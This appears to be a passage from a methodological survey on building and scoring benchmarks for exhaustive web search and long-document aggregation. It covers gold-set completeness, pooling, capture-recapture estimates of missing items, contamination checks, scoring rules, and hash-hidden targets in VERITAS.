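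Gupta and colleagues posted the full DeepSearchQA file, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Lan and colleagues also reuse public material, so a model that has learned a WideSearch table may know the answer to its disguised version. Jeong releases most of the evaluation data only on request, because an agent could otherwise find the answers in its searches. But the public samples include full gold tables for the airline and election tasks, so those two no longer have that protection. Withholding data also makes it hard for outsiders to check the gold tables for omissions.

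The best defence before a release is to test what models already know. WideSearch and GISA reject a question only if a model answers it perfectly from memory. Jeong is stricter and rejects a table if a model without web access can reproduce half of its cells. The stricter limit is clearly better for large tables, since a model could know most of a table and still fail to reproduce it perfectly.

Two recent single-answer tests use other methods to stop models from answering from memory, and these would also suit tasks that ask for lists. Each question in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes at least one clue that depends on recent facts, so older training data is not enough. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a planned yearly update that would remove questions most leading models can answer without the web and add new ones about more recent events.

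There is still little evidence that leaked answers distort scores on exhaustive tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5, the newest model in their test, answered 18.4% of the stable questions perfectly (41 of 223) but only 11.3% of the live ones (17 of 150), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference. They suspect that Kimi had seen some of the stable answers in training. That is plausible, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty, and testing nine models made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap.

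### Wording the boundary

A well-worded question lets two careful people working independently draw up the same list. The examples below are based on the tasks above.

| Loose wording | What people could disagree about | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost airlines operating in Korea | Whether foreign airlines that fly to Korea count | Low-cost airlines licensed in Korea |
| Every concert on her tours | Whether cancelled shows count | Every tour concert that took place |
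| World Bank data from 2023 | Whether 2023 is the year measured or the year of publication | World Bank figures for the year 2023 |
| Life expectancy above 75 | Whether exactly 75 was meant to count | Life expectancy of 75 or more |
| The five greenest cities | What to do about a tie for fifth place | The five greenest cities and any tied with the fifth |
| Winners of local elections from 2018 to 2022 | Whether by-elections count | Winners of the regular local elections of 2018 and 2022 |

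Small slips in a threshold can change the answer. The vaccination prompt includes countries with a life expectancy of exactly 75 or an immunisation rate of exactly 85%, but Gupta and colleagues write "more than" for these conditions in their summary of the steps. A gold list compiled from the summary could therefore leave out countries that the prompt includes.

The question should also define a row and name the columns that identify it, as the concert task does by requiring one line per show. If sources may disagree, it should specify which one to use, even though this tells the agent where to look. If the order of the answer matters, the question needs a sorting rule and a way to break ties, and Zhu and colleagues require both for their tables. It should also specify what to enter when a fact doesn't exist. For example, one of Jeong's easy tasks is to find who discovered each planet in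 the solar system, but Venus has no discoverer because people have seen it since prehistory.

Wording such as "all 17 provinces" defines the set clearly, but the agent can use the number to decide when to stop. Naming the official category and the date can define the set just as clearly without revealing the total.

Before settling on the wording, the writer can ask someone who hasn't seen the gold list to answer the question, then compare that answer with the list. If they differ because one person overlooked an item, the list needs correcting, but if the two people understood a word differently, the question needs rewording.

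## Writing long-input tasks that cannot be answered from a few passages

Someone writing a long-input task already has every item, because the items are all in the document given to the model. But it is hard to write a question that depends on most of the document and has an answer short enough to check. Summaries depend on the whole text but are long, and readers disagree about which ones are good, while needle-in-a-haystack tests are easy to grade but depend on only one sentence. Bertsch and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed Oolong to test use of the whole document and still be easy to grade, by asking for statistics such as a count or the most common label.

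A question about a long document may need only a small part of it. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, proposed describing tasks by two properties other than length. Scope is how much information the answer requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document has a large scope, because every word matters, but low dispersion, because there is nothing to search for.

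*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker, Gouk and colleagues, 2026) separately measures scope, how scattered the evidence is, and the number of dependent reasoning steps. Among inputs of the same length, models scored lower as any of the three increased. Longer inputs lowered scores sharply when the evidence was scattered but had little effect when it was in one place. Task writers should therefore report how much of the input each question needs as well as its length in tokens.

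### Building an Oolong-synth document

Oolong-synth, the artificial half of the benchmark, uses documents that a program assembles from short, labelled texts. Bertsch and colleagues took these texts from ten existing text classification datasets, each with two to ten labels, including news stories labelled by topic and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They set aside two datasets, spam messages and the general-knowledge questions described earlier, for developing systems and used the other eight for the test.

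The researchers then removed bad examples, because a wrong label here can affect many of the questions about a document, while in an ordinary classification test it affects only one. They gave the texts to two modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, and dropped any text that both misclassified. Many of these had plainly incorrect labels, such as an app review that read "Kill Me" and was labeled "positive". The filter removed at most 0.635% of any dataset.

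A wrong label passes this filter if either model assigns the same label. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a document with 3,000 texts contains about three, so a model that classifies every text correctly could give a count that differs from the gold answer.

To assemble a document, the program works out how many texts of average length would fill 95% of the target length. It draws a new random distribution of labels, so a model can't rely on the label frequencies in the original dataset. It then picks texts to fit this distribution and gives each one a date and a user number. The target lengths range from about 1,000 tokens to about 4 million, each double the previous one.

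Documents of the same length can require very different amounts of work. A 128,000-token document holds about 2,700 of the test's shortest texts, which are claims about the meanings of words, but only about 320 film reviews.

The program makes two documents per dataset at each length and asks 25 questions about each. This reduces costs because a model's provider can reuse its processing of a document for all 25 questions. But the 400 test questions at each length come from only 16 documents, so one document that a model handles badly can affect 25 answers. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which reuses some of the questions, reduces this problem by spreading each sample of 25 across all 16 documents.

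### How much of the document a question needs

Oolong-synth has three types of question. Counting questions are about labels across the whole document, for example which label is least common or how many texts have a given label. User questions compare users or cover only certain users' texts. Timeline questions are about changes over time, such as the month in which one label first became more common than another. The question comes after the document, so the model cannot look for particular users or dates while reading.

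An exact count for the whole document requires the model to classify every text. A question about three users requires it to look through the whole document but classify only those users' texts. A few questions require no classification. For example, a model can find the user who appears most often by counting user numbers, which are given in the document.

A model can skip texts and still name the most common label if that label is far ahead. Suppose a document has 3,000 texts, of which 60% are positive and 40% negative. A model that classifies only a random 100 of them will name the right label about 98% of the time. If the split is 52% to 48%, it will be right only about 65% of the time. Five of the eight test datasets have just two labels, so a random guess at the most common one is right half the time. Bertsch and colleagues calculate a score for random guessing, which readers need for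 comparison.

Sampling works badly for exact counts. In the 60/40 document, an estimate based on 100 texts would be off by about 100 or more half the time. A task writer can make a question depend on the whole document by asking for an exact count or for a comparison between labels that are almost equally common. With either kind of question, a mislabeled text is also more likely to make the gold answer wrong.

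### Partial credit for near misses

Bertsch and colleagues require an exact match when the answer is a label, a date, a user or a comparison. If it is a number, a near miss earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|true count − answer|

| Error | Score | Error as a share of a true count of 10 | Error as a share of a true count of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.1% |
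| 3 | 0.42 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 100% | 1% |

This rule distinguishes a model that is off by one from a model that is guessing, which an all-or-nothing rule would not. But it ignores the size of the true count. A model that finds 7 items out of 10 gets the same 0.42 as a model that finds 997 out of 1,000, or one that answers zero when the true count is three.

The rule also affects comparisons between lengths. A model that always overlooks 1% of the texts it should count would score 0.75 when the true count is 100, 0.42 when it is 300 and 0.06 when it is 1,000. Its scores on counting questions would fall as documents get longer, even though it overlooks the same share of texts. Part of any decline with length may therefore come from the scoring rule.

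A rule based on relative error would avoid this, but it would give nearly full marks to a count that missed 10 items out of 1,000. When every omission matters, as when counting the customers who bought a faulty product, absolute error is the better measure. Both rules give full marks when omissions and wrong inclusions cancel out, as in the earlier airline example.

### Transcripts with statistics compiled by fans

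The role-playing show in Oolong-real is *Critical Role*, whose cast play Dungeons & Dragons. Each document contains one to 24 episodes, or about 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. Players roll dice to find out whether their characters' actions succeed, and a fan project called CritRoleStats has recorded the rolls and spells in each episode by hand. Bertsch and colleagues turned these records into questions, such as what percentage of rolls were a particular number.

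A model has to follow the conversation to count correctly. In one passage, the players roll to decide who acts first. They mention many numbers, and one player says "21" before correcting it to 22, but there are only seven rolls. In another, a player rolls, learns that his target is too far away for a bonus, and takes back the move to run closer and roll again. The correct count treats the two rolls as one, but a careful reader might count both, and a question like "Total number of rolls in this episode?" doesn't specify how to count a roll that is redone.

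Bertsch and colleagues argue that dedicated fans who check one another's work are far more careful than paid annotators with no connection to the show, though they accept that some errors may remain. That seems reasonable, but under the scoring rule, a model that answers correctly loses a quarter of its marks on any question whose gold count is off by one.

The questions also vary in how much of the transcript a model must read to answer them. A total could depend on any part of an episode, although much of the conversation is irrelevant to it. A model can name the first spell in an episode without reading past it, so a high score on that question is little evidence that the model used the whole episode.

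The fans' statistics are public, so a model might have learned them in training. The researchers checked this by giving three models 100 questions with the campaign and episode numbers but no transcript. Each model tried three times, and the best attempt got six right. No model gave the same correct number all three times, and the other correct answers were guesses at common types of roll. This is good evidence that those models had not memorised the answers, especially as the real test leaves out the episode numbers, but newer models would need the same check.

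### Questions about databases and research papers

Running a database query is another way to get an exact answer. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2024) introduces HoloBench, which is built from five databases on subjects such as wine, flights and football. It has 90 questions, each with a matching database query. A program selects rows from a database and turns each into a sentence, such as one giving an airport's location and elevation. It mixes these sentences with irrelevant ones and runs the query on the selected rows to get the correct answer. Each new selection produces a new document and answer without annotators.

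This method lets researchers control how much of the input matters. In one setting, the relevant text is always 2,000 tokens long while the whole input grows from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so at the longest length only about 3% of the input is relevant. In the other setting, half of the input is always relevant, so the amount of relevant text grows with the length. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a longer document from the effect of having more facts to combine.

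HoloBench's gold answers would allow stricter scoring than it uses. A judge model checks whether each row of the gold answer appears in the response, and gives full credit for an exact match and half for a partial one. Extra rows don't lower the score, so it measures recall but not precision. For example, if the question asks for buildings that have a room with a capacity above 50, a model could list every building and get full marks.

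*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AGGBench, which is closer to a search through a company's files. It has 362 questions about 45 research papers on one technical subject, such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" 100 of the questions have one condition, and the other 262 combine two or three. The largest answer contains 29 entities.

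To find the gold answers, the researchers split the papers into 4,755 passages. For each question, a language model judged whether each passage contained evidence that something qualified. This removed the clear negatives, and people checked the remaining cases and corrected about 10% of the model's labels. For the main test, the researchers added unrelated documents, bringing the total to 16,294 passages. They also dropped some questions that had become too broad. Only 1.09% of the passages contain evidence for any of the remaining questions, but a system has to consider all of them to be sure it has found everything.

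AGGBench reports the absolute error in the count and the relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true count. An error of 3 is a relative error of 0.3 when the true count is 10 and 0.003 when it is 1,000. Answering zero every time would give a relative error of about 1. AGGBench also reports the share of gold evidence passages that a system kept for its final answer, which is important because a guess can be close to the true count. With GPT-4o mini, a basic retrieval system had an average relative error of 0.53, better than the 0.86 for the researchers' own system. But the basic system kept less than 1% of the evidence, compared with 21% for theirs.

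### Earlier counting tests

Some earlier tests used artificial text because it made counting tasks easy to set up. In one task from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a long list of words and must name the ten most common. Each of those ten appears 30 times, and every other word appears three times. The program makes the list longer by adding more rare words, without changing these counts.

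A model can usually do this task without reading the whole list, because the common words appear 30 times each and the others only three. If the words are in random order, a model that counts correctly in a random third of the list will identify all ten common words at least 96% of the time. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), which extends the test to 26 languages, includes a harder version in which the common words appear 20 times and the others 10 times. A model that reads only part of that list is much more likely to choose the wrong words.

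RULER's other word task asks for the three most frequent words in a coded text. The program gives the word ranked k a share of the text proportional to 1/k². The top rank goes to meaningless filler, so the three answers make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text, and the next word about 2%. These shares stay almost the same at every length, so a sample large enough to find the answers in a short text is also large enough for a long one. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated, meaning that the leading models already score close to the maximum, but says this is not yet true of Oolong-synth.

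*Counting-Stars* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2024) plants 32 sentences at regular intervals in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Each sentence gives the number of stars a little penguin counted, and the model has to list all 32 numbers. The planted sentences make up well under 1% of the longest inputs, so the test is closer to a multi-needle search than to Oolong-synth.

Song and colleagues originally planned to ask for the total number of stars. Models usually did badly, and a wrong total could mean that a model had missed sentences, forgotten some of them or added incorrectly. Asking for a list of the numbers shows which ones are missing and requires no addition. Wrong counts in Oolong are as hard to interpret as wrong totals.

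| Test | Input | How much of it an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Oolong-synth | Short labelled texts | Every text for an exact count, fewer for some other questions |
| Oolong-real | Game transcripts | Every roll or spell for a total, one passage for the first spell |
| HoloBench | Database rows as sentences | Up to 2,000 tokens, or up to half of the input |
| AGGBench | Research papers and unrelated documents | Evidence on up to 29 entities, in about 1% of passages |
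| RULER's common-word task | A list of words | About a third is usually enough |
| Counting-Stars | Unrelated text with planted sentences | 32 sentences, well under 1% of the longest inputs |

### Whether a simple loop defeats the test

Each text in an Oolong-synth document can be classified without reading the others. A short program could therefore go through the document line by line, ask a language model to label each text, and add up the results. The model would never have to process a long input, so the test arguably measures a difficulty that any programmer can avoid.

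Bertsch and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the same method would solve many existing tests, since a program could check whether each sentence in a haystack contains the needle. They also argue that Oolong-synth reflects how people use language models. Users often upload a large file and ask a question about it, and those who revise their prompts are more likely to add details than to divide the task. Finally, they offer Oolong-real, whose documents are harder for a program to split.

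The argument about users is a good reason to test a model on its own, but it is weaker for agents that can run code, because an agent may write the loop without the user asking. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, argue more generally that a developer can always store a long input as a file and give the model a tool for reading parts of it.

Oolong-real transcripts can also be split, though this appears to be hard. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents that divide the transcripts into chunks and pass them to sub-agents, each with its own context window. But a conversation has no natural boundary after every line. If a player rolls at the end of one chunk and takes back the move at the start of the next, two sub-agents may count two rolls where the gold answer has one.

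The objection applies even more strongly to RULER's word tasks, which an ordinary program can solve without a language model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues define a correct answer in AGGBench as the qualifying entities from every passage, with duplicates merged, which is close to describing a loop over the passages. But checking all 16,294 passages for each question would take a lot of computation, and the system would still have to recognise when two papers use different names for the same dataset. Anyone reporting a score on these tests should therefore state whether the system could run code or divide the input, and how many model calls it made.

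## Compiling an answer set and checking that nothing is missing

When a program assembles a long document from labelled texts, it can also count the labels to produce the correct answer. For a web test, the builders have to search exhaustively themselves and compile a list of correct items before they can score an agent. Gaps or errors in that list can make the completeness scores inaccurate.

### What a gap in the gold set does to scores

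Suppose an artist recorded 50 songs and the gold set lists 40 of them. An agent that finds all 50 has perfect recall, but its precision is only 40/50 because the ten extra songs count as errors. Its F1 is 0.89, and it fails the all-or-nothing standard. A less thorough agent that finds only the 40 listed songs gets a perfect score.

This is the evaluation paradox described earlier. Wu and colleagues add that an agent's measured performance cannot exceed the annotators' coverage, and that an agent scores better if it repeats their omissions. If the annotator who found no radio shows by the singer KAF had supplied the gold answer, an agent that named a real series would have lost marks as if it had invented it.

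Adding annotators may not catch the missing items. Wu and colleagues point out that people without specialist knowledge are likely to miss the same items, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that the list is complete. Wu and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks with a known answer instead of trying to improve the lists.

A substantial minority of the items that a benchmark marks wrong may be correct answers missing from its gold set, at least when the gold set comes from existing labels or categories. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examines a related task, in which language models extract facts from documents. Of the extracted facts that the benchmark counted as errors, two judge models classified 20.5% of a Qwen model's and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's as supported by the document but missing from the gold labels. Judge models make mistakes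 too, and some of the mismatches reflect the dataset's own way of using terms. But the share was even higher in the QUEST sample described earlier.

### Repeated searching by people

For WideSearch, one annotator compiled a table for each question and recorded every query and the number of pages consulted. Several annotators then repeated the searches and revised the entries. Wong and colleagues report that several people who cross-check their work can reach a success rate of nearly 100% if they have enough time.

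People working alone did far worse. Wong and colleagues gave ten new annotators two tasks each. The annotators could use any tools, including AI assistants, and take as long as they needed to feel confident that their answers were complete. Four of the 20 answer tables were fully correct. The average F1 was 69.2 for rows and 82.4 for cells.

With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Errors in the gold tables may also have caused some of the failures, since any difference from the tables counted against the person. Even so, the result suggests that a searcher's confidence is poor evidence that a list is complete, and that a list compiled by one person needs checking before it becomes a gold set.

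Wu and colleagues "strongly question" the figure of nearly 100%. The disagreement is partly about what the figure measures. It shows that people working together can reproduce the gold table, but if they all overlook the same concert, they will reproduce the omission too. However, Wu and colleagues base their doubt on general reasoning and their own KAF example, rather than on missing rows in WideSearch tables. The figure seems good evidence that the tables contain few careless errors, but weak evidence that they contain every hard-to-find item.

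WideSearch's last quality check mainly tests the grading rather than the completeness of the gold tables. The builders collected a commercial system's answer to each task and had both human experts and the scoring program rate it. If the two ratings were less than 95% similar, they revised the task and its gold table. If the expert and the program both rely on a table that lacks a concert, their ratings will agree and the omission will not be corrected.

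Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each DeepSearchQA prompt without seeing its writer's answer. The builders then compared the answers and investigated every difference. They decided whether the original answer needed updating, the reviewer had made a mistake or the prompt was ambiguous, and they removed ambiguous prompts. Hiding the original answer helps because a reviewer who sees it may only confirm the items listed and not look for others.

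The benefit of extra reviewers depends on how independently they search. Suppose the writer and the three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an obscure item that belongs in the answer. The chance that all four miss it is less than 1% if they search independently, but still about 30% if they all rely on the same incomplete web page.

When two lists differ, the builders also need a way to combine them, and their choice can affect scores. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments. Its recall was 75.5% against a gold set of every issue that either annotator had listed, but 84.1% against only the issues that both had listed. The whole difference came from 20 judgments, because the other 30 each had only one annotator.

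For an exhaustive task, keeping every item that either searcher found lets in mistakes, while keeping only the items both found discards the obscure ones that the second searcher was added to find. Checking the evidence for each disputed item, as Gupta and colleagues did, takes longer but avoids both problems.

### Repeating the search with a second agent

Jeong automated most of these checks for Ko-WideSearch. One agent builds a table, and a second agent, given only the question, lists the table's members again. The table passes if the F1 between the two lists reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, two 20-item lists that share 18 items would pass, even though each has two items the other lacks.

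Jeong describes this agreement as a proxy for completeness and for a clear boundary. It is probably better at testing the boundary, because two agents that interpret "low-cost airline" differently will produce different lists. It is less useful for finding items that both agents miss, especially if they use similar models and the same search engine. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove more generally in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if all the agents depend on the same representation of the items, one cannot tell a correct consensus from a wrong one from their outputs alone, however many agents there are.

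A separate pass looks up every fact about the known members again in a second source. If the values in a column disagree with that source, the pipeline drops the column and rewrites the question to leave it out. Each table must keep at least one column. This check removes many doubtful facts, but it cannot find a missing row because it starts from the rows already in the table. Dropping disputed columns may also make the benchmark easier than real research, where people often need facts that sources disagree on.

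The second lookup needs a comparison rule that ignores differences in formatting. Jeong found that a simple rule treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as different values and dropped columns that were stable. Finally, a native Korean speaker reviewed a sample of tables from all three difficulty levels for missing members, unclear boundaries, wrong cells and facts likely to change. No formal study tested whether different reviewers would agree.

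| Check | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several people repeat the search and revise the table | Careless omissions and copying errors | Items absent from the sources they all use |
| Researchers who cannot see the original answer | The writer's omissions and ambiguous wording | Items that every researcher overlooks |
| A second agent lists the members again | Unclear boundaries and chance omissions | Items that neither agent finds, and small differences within the threshold |
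| A second lookup of each column | Wrong or disputed facts | Missing rows |
| Comparison of human and automatic ratings | Faulty grading rules | Items absent from the gold table |

### Pooling the finds of many systems

Researchers who study search engines have dealt with incomplete answer sets for decades. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) explains their usual method, which is called pooling. For each topic, the organisers combine the highest-ranked documents from many search systems, and a person judges whether each one is relevant. All documents outside this pool count as irrelevant.

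Pooling greatly reduces the number of judgments assessors have to make. The collection for the eighth TREC competition, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. The organisers pooled the top 100 documents from 71 sets of results, which left assessors with 86,830 judgments, about 0.3% of all possible pairs of topic and document. NIST's answer keys for list questions, described earlier, used the same idea.

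In *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) examined what the early TREC pools had missed. He found that comparisons between systems were reliable, but that many relevant documents were missing and measured recall was probably too high. According to a NIST summary of the study, the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. The fairly even spread across systems helps explain why comparisons between them were still reliable.

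Zobel also tested whether a pool would be unfair to a system that had not contributed to it. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had found and recalculated its score. On average, scores changed by 0.5% for one year's collection and 2.2% for another.

Buckley and colleagues later found a system for which the change was much larger. Their collection had more than a million news articles, and 50 sets of results contributed to the pool. Most systems favoured articles containing the words in the topic's title. One system instead took its search terms from articles that people had judged relevant in an older collection. It found 405 relevant articles that no other system had contributed. Without them in the answer set, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. Buckley and colleagues explain that a large collection has enough articles with the title words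 to fill the pool and keep out other relevant ones. They also warn that Zobel's test cannot detect this bias if all the systems in the pool work similarly.

Neural search systems raised the same concern. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes that nobody had systematically studied whether collections built with traditional systems were fair to neural ones. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on TREC-8 in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). They pooled results from three neural systems, two conventional ones and 52 older sets of results that the original pool had left out. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant. Adding these to the gold set barely changed the ranking of systems.

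Voorhees and colleagues credit the depth and variety of the original pool, which included results from searches that involved people. Someone who pools answers from three agents that use the same search engine cannot expect the same protection against missing items.

The reassuring results from TREC are also mostly about how systems rank against each other. A test of exhaustive search measures how complete the answers are, so its gold set must meet a higher standard. If the gold set lacks a single item, every truly complete answer fails the all-or-nothing test, even if the systems are ranked correctly.

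Newer benchmarks have adapted pooling to agents. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks, collected every document that three models had retrieved or opened on 423 questions, which produced 41,312 new question-document pairs. A filter selected 4,403 of these for judging, and the judges did not know which model had found each document. The remaining pairs are still unjudged.

*QO-Bench* (2026), which includes list questions about events in news articles, has a similar gap. Its builders judged 1,376 of 16,414 candidate events and accepted 614, while one system's database contained about 5.6 times as many events as the gold set. They therefore treat an item outside the pool as unjudged and report precision as a lower bound, which is more accurate than counting every extra item as an error.

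The growing gold tables in *Table-as-Search* include items that the researchers' own agents found, so a new agent may be at a disadvantage until someone has checked the extra items it finds.

### Estimating what two searchers both missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same calculation can roughly estimate how many items are missing from a list.

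Suppose two people search separately for an artist's songs, and someone confirms that all their finds are correct. The first person finds 45 songs and the second finds 40, with 36 songs on both lists. Together they have found 45 + 40 − 36 = 49 songs. The second person found 36 of the first person's 45 songs, or 80%. If that person was just as likely to find the songs the first one missed, then the 40 songs on the second list are about 80% of the total:

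estimated total = 45 × 40 / 36 = 50

The combined list therefore seems to lack one song. Multiplying the nine songs that only the first person found by the four that only the second person found, then dividing by the 36 they both found, also gives one. Even if all the assumptions hold, the true number could easily be zero or three by chance.

The estimate is too low when the searchers share sources. Suppose the artist recorded 60 songs. Two independent searchers who found 45 and 40 of them should have about 30 in common (45 × 40 / 60). But if both started with the same fan site, they might have 36 in common, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 50. Both lists would then look more complete than they are.

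Using separate sources does not entirely remove the problem. Hit singles are easier to find than obscure guest appearances in any source, so two lists will tend to contain the same well-known songs. A song that neither person could have found has no effect on the overlap.

Chang and Zhang show that the calculation gives a minimum for the number of missing items, as long as one searcher finding an item doesn't make the other less likely to find it. A high estimate is therefore a clear sign that the list is incomplete, but items may still be missing when the estimate is low.

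In Chang and Zhang's worked example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Most of the accepted papers were recommended by only one reviewer. Chang and Zhang calculate from the overlaps that the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so their recall was at most 44%. Without the overlap data, they could only have said that recall was between 13% and 100%.

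The estimate can also be too high. If one person searches only Korean sources and the other only English ones, they may have few finds in common even if their combined list is complete. Counting one song as two because it has two titles has a similar effect. Builders should merge duplicates and remove wrong items before calculating the estimate.

Overlap can also help them decide whether to recruit another searcher. In the song example, 13 songs appear on only one list. By Chang and Zhang's formula, a third searcher similar to the first two would add at most 13/2 = 6.5 new songs on average. A specialist with different sources could add more.

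To estimate how many items are missing without making assumptions about the searchers, someone has to check a random sample of what they left out. In the example with 1,000 papers, experts could review a random 192 of the 800 papers that no AI reviewer had recommended. They could then estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. A test builder with a fixed set of documents can do the same. For AGGBench, people would read a random sample of the passages that the language model had ruled out.

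The web has no list of unexamined items to sample from. As a partial substitute, a builder can pick random parts of the task and search them much more thoroughly. For the Taylor Swift table, the builder could pick several months at random and check venue records and local newspapers for each one. If those searches turned up missing concerts, the rest of the table would probably have gaps too.

### Answers that age

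Including a date in the question keeps later events from changing the answer, but sources can also revise past data. Suppose the World Bank changed a country's measles immunisation rate for 2023 from 84% to 85%. If the country met the other conditions of the vaccination task, it would now belong in the answer.

Builders can make later checks easier by saving a copy of each source and recording when they consulted it. Jeong records only one source address per table, usually the page that lists the members, so anyone rechecking the ages of the election winners has to find the sources again.

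Jeong designed the pipeline so it can recheck tables automatically. A recheck can flag a difference, but someone still has to find the cause. If an airline bought a plane after the date in the question, the gold table should stay as it is. If the original count was wrong, the table needs correcting. If a source has revised an old figure, the builders could accept both values or specify which edition of the data to use.

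### Correcting the gold set after release

No independent audit of the gold sets in WideSearch or DeepSearchQA appears to have been published, so nobody outside the projects can say how many items the sets lack. Any gaps in WideSearch also affect DeepWideSearch, which reuses many of its tables.

Audits of other benchmarks show that errors can remain even after the builders review and revise their work. *SALUS* (2026) checked 200 random tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers had changed 21 of these 68 tasks in a November 2025 update but left the other 47 alone. The error rate for database queries is a poor guide to the number of items missing from a list.

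Answers that are lists or counts are particularly hard to correct. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) revises a test on long documents. Its reviewers looked at questions that one system had answered confidently but received no marks for. They thoroughly checked several types of question, but not those that require counting or listing. In about 95 questions of those two types, a capable system disagreed with the gold answer and the reviewers could not prove the gold answer wrong. They documented these cases and left the gold answers unchanged.

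Starting with a system's apparent errors is efficient, but it can bias the corrections. Reviewers will find correct items that the system returned and the gold set lacks, but overlook items that both lack. A random sample of tasks, like the one for BIRD, avoids this bias and also gives an estimate of the overall error rate.

Judging the new documents that each added system finds can make comparisons fairer. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with six families of search models and four datasets. When the researchers treated documents that only one family had found as irrelevant, 19 pairs of systems swapped places in the rankings. Ten of these swaps were in one dataset, and another had none. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined the comparison prevented all 19.

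For an exhaustive task, the most promising additions to the answer set are items that several different agents return. Each still needs evidence, because agents can make the same mistakes as well as the same omissions. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists Pluto as a planet, and several agents could easily do the same.

A fair procedure lets anyone propose an item with a source. Reviewers then decide whether it meets the wording of the question, without knowing which system found it. If they accept a concert that the gold table lacks, they should also look for others that the builders may have missed for the same reason. Until they decide, the scoring program can ignore the item so that it neither earns nor loses marks. After a correction, the maintainers should rescore all saved answers, because a new gold item raises the scores of agents that found it and lowers those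 of agents that did not.

### A procedure for building the set

1. **Define the set.** Write down what counts as an item, which date applies and what to do when sources disagree.
2. **Search separately.** Have at least two people compile lists without seeing each other's work. Give them different starting points, such as official records and news archives.
3. **Add finds from agents.** Use agents with different models and search engines, and record who or what found each item.
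4. **Verify the candidates.** Merge duplicates and check every item against a source without revealing who found it.
5. **Resolve the differences.** If people understood the question differently, reword it and repeat the affected searches.
6. **Estimate the gap.** Compare the separate lists using capture-recapture, and treat the result as a minimum if they share sources.
7. **Search random parts again.** If new items keep appearing, drop the task or label its gold set as incomplete and its precision scores as lower bounds.
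8. **Check the other columns.** Look up each fact in a second source, and keep copies of the pages.
9. **Publish a numbered version.** Include the date of the data, the sources and any unresolved cases.
10. **Keep reviewing.** Examine agents' extra finds and a random sample of tasks on a regular schedule, then publish the corrections and the new scores together.

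## Tests whose complete answer is known by construction

Even a carefully compiled gold set may be incomplete. Builders can instead design a task around an answer they already know, as Oolong-synth does by assembling documents from labelled texts. For search tasks, they can hide a known target among real items on the web, invent a small world and write its documents, or limit the search to a fixed collection.

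Wu and colleagues presented VERITAS at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The agent being tested searches real websites, but the question identifies the hidden target by a code that no search engine can use.

### Hiding an item behind a hash

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. VERITAS uses one called MD5, which produces 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same text always has the same hash, but even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 9e107d9d, and adding a full stop changes this to e4d909c2. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but the only practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash is to guess texts and hash each one.

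One of the easiest tasks is to find which of Google's AI models on Hugging Face has a name that produces a given hash. The hash is unrelated to the model's purpose or age, so searching for the hash is useless. The agent has to collect the names and hash each one with a short program. The correct answer is "google/multiberts-seed_17".

The builder of this task needs to know only one of Google's models. If the builder's list lacks 20 others, the gold answer is still right, so an agent that finds those 20 is not penalized for searching more thoroughly than the builder did. New tasks also cost very little to make because they need neither annotators nor a judge model.

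An item the builder doesn't know about can never be the target, so an agent never loses marks for missing it. If the targets all come from one official list, the test measures how well agents cover that list, which may be incomplete.

### Four levels of difficulty

| Level | What the agent must do | Part of a sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | List the items from one source and hash their names | Google's models on Hugging Face |
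| Medium | Complete seven listing tasks and find the one result that has the hash | Andrew Ng's publications after 2020 |
| Hard | Look up a fact about each item and hash that fact | The first line of the lyrics of each song by KAF |
| Extra Hard | Complete seven harder tasks, mostly with hashes of their own, and find which formatted answer has the final hash | Billie Eilish's singles and their Spotify addresses |

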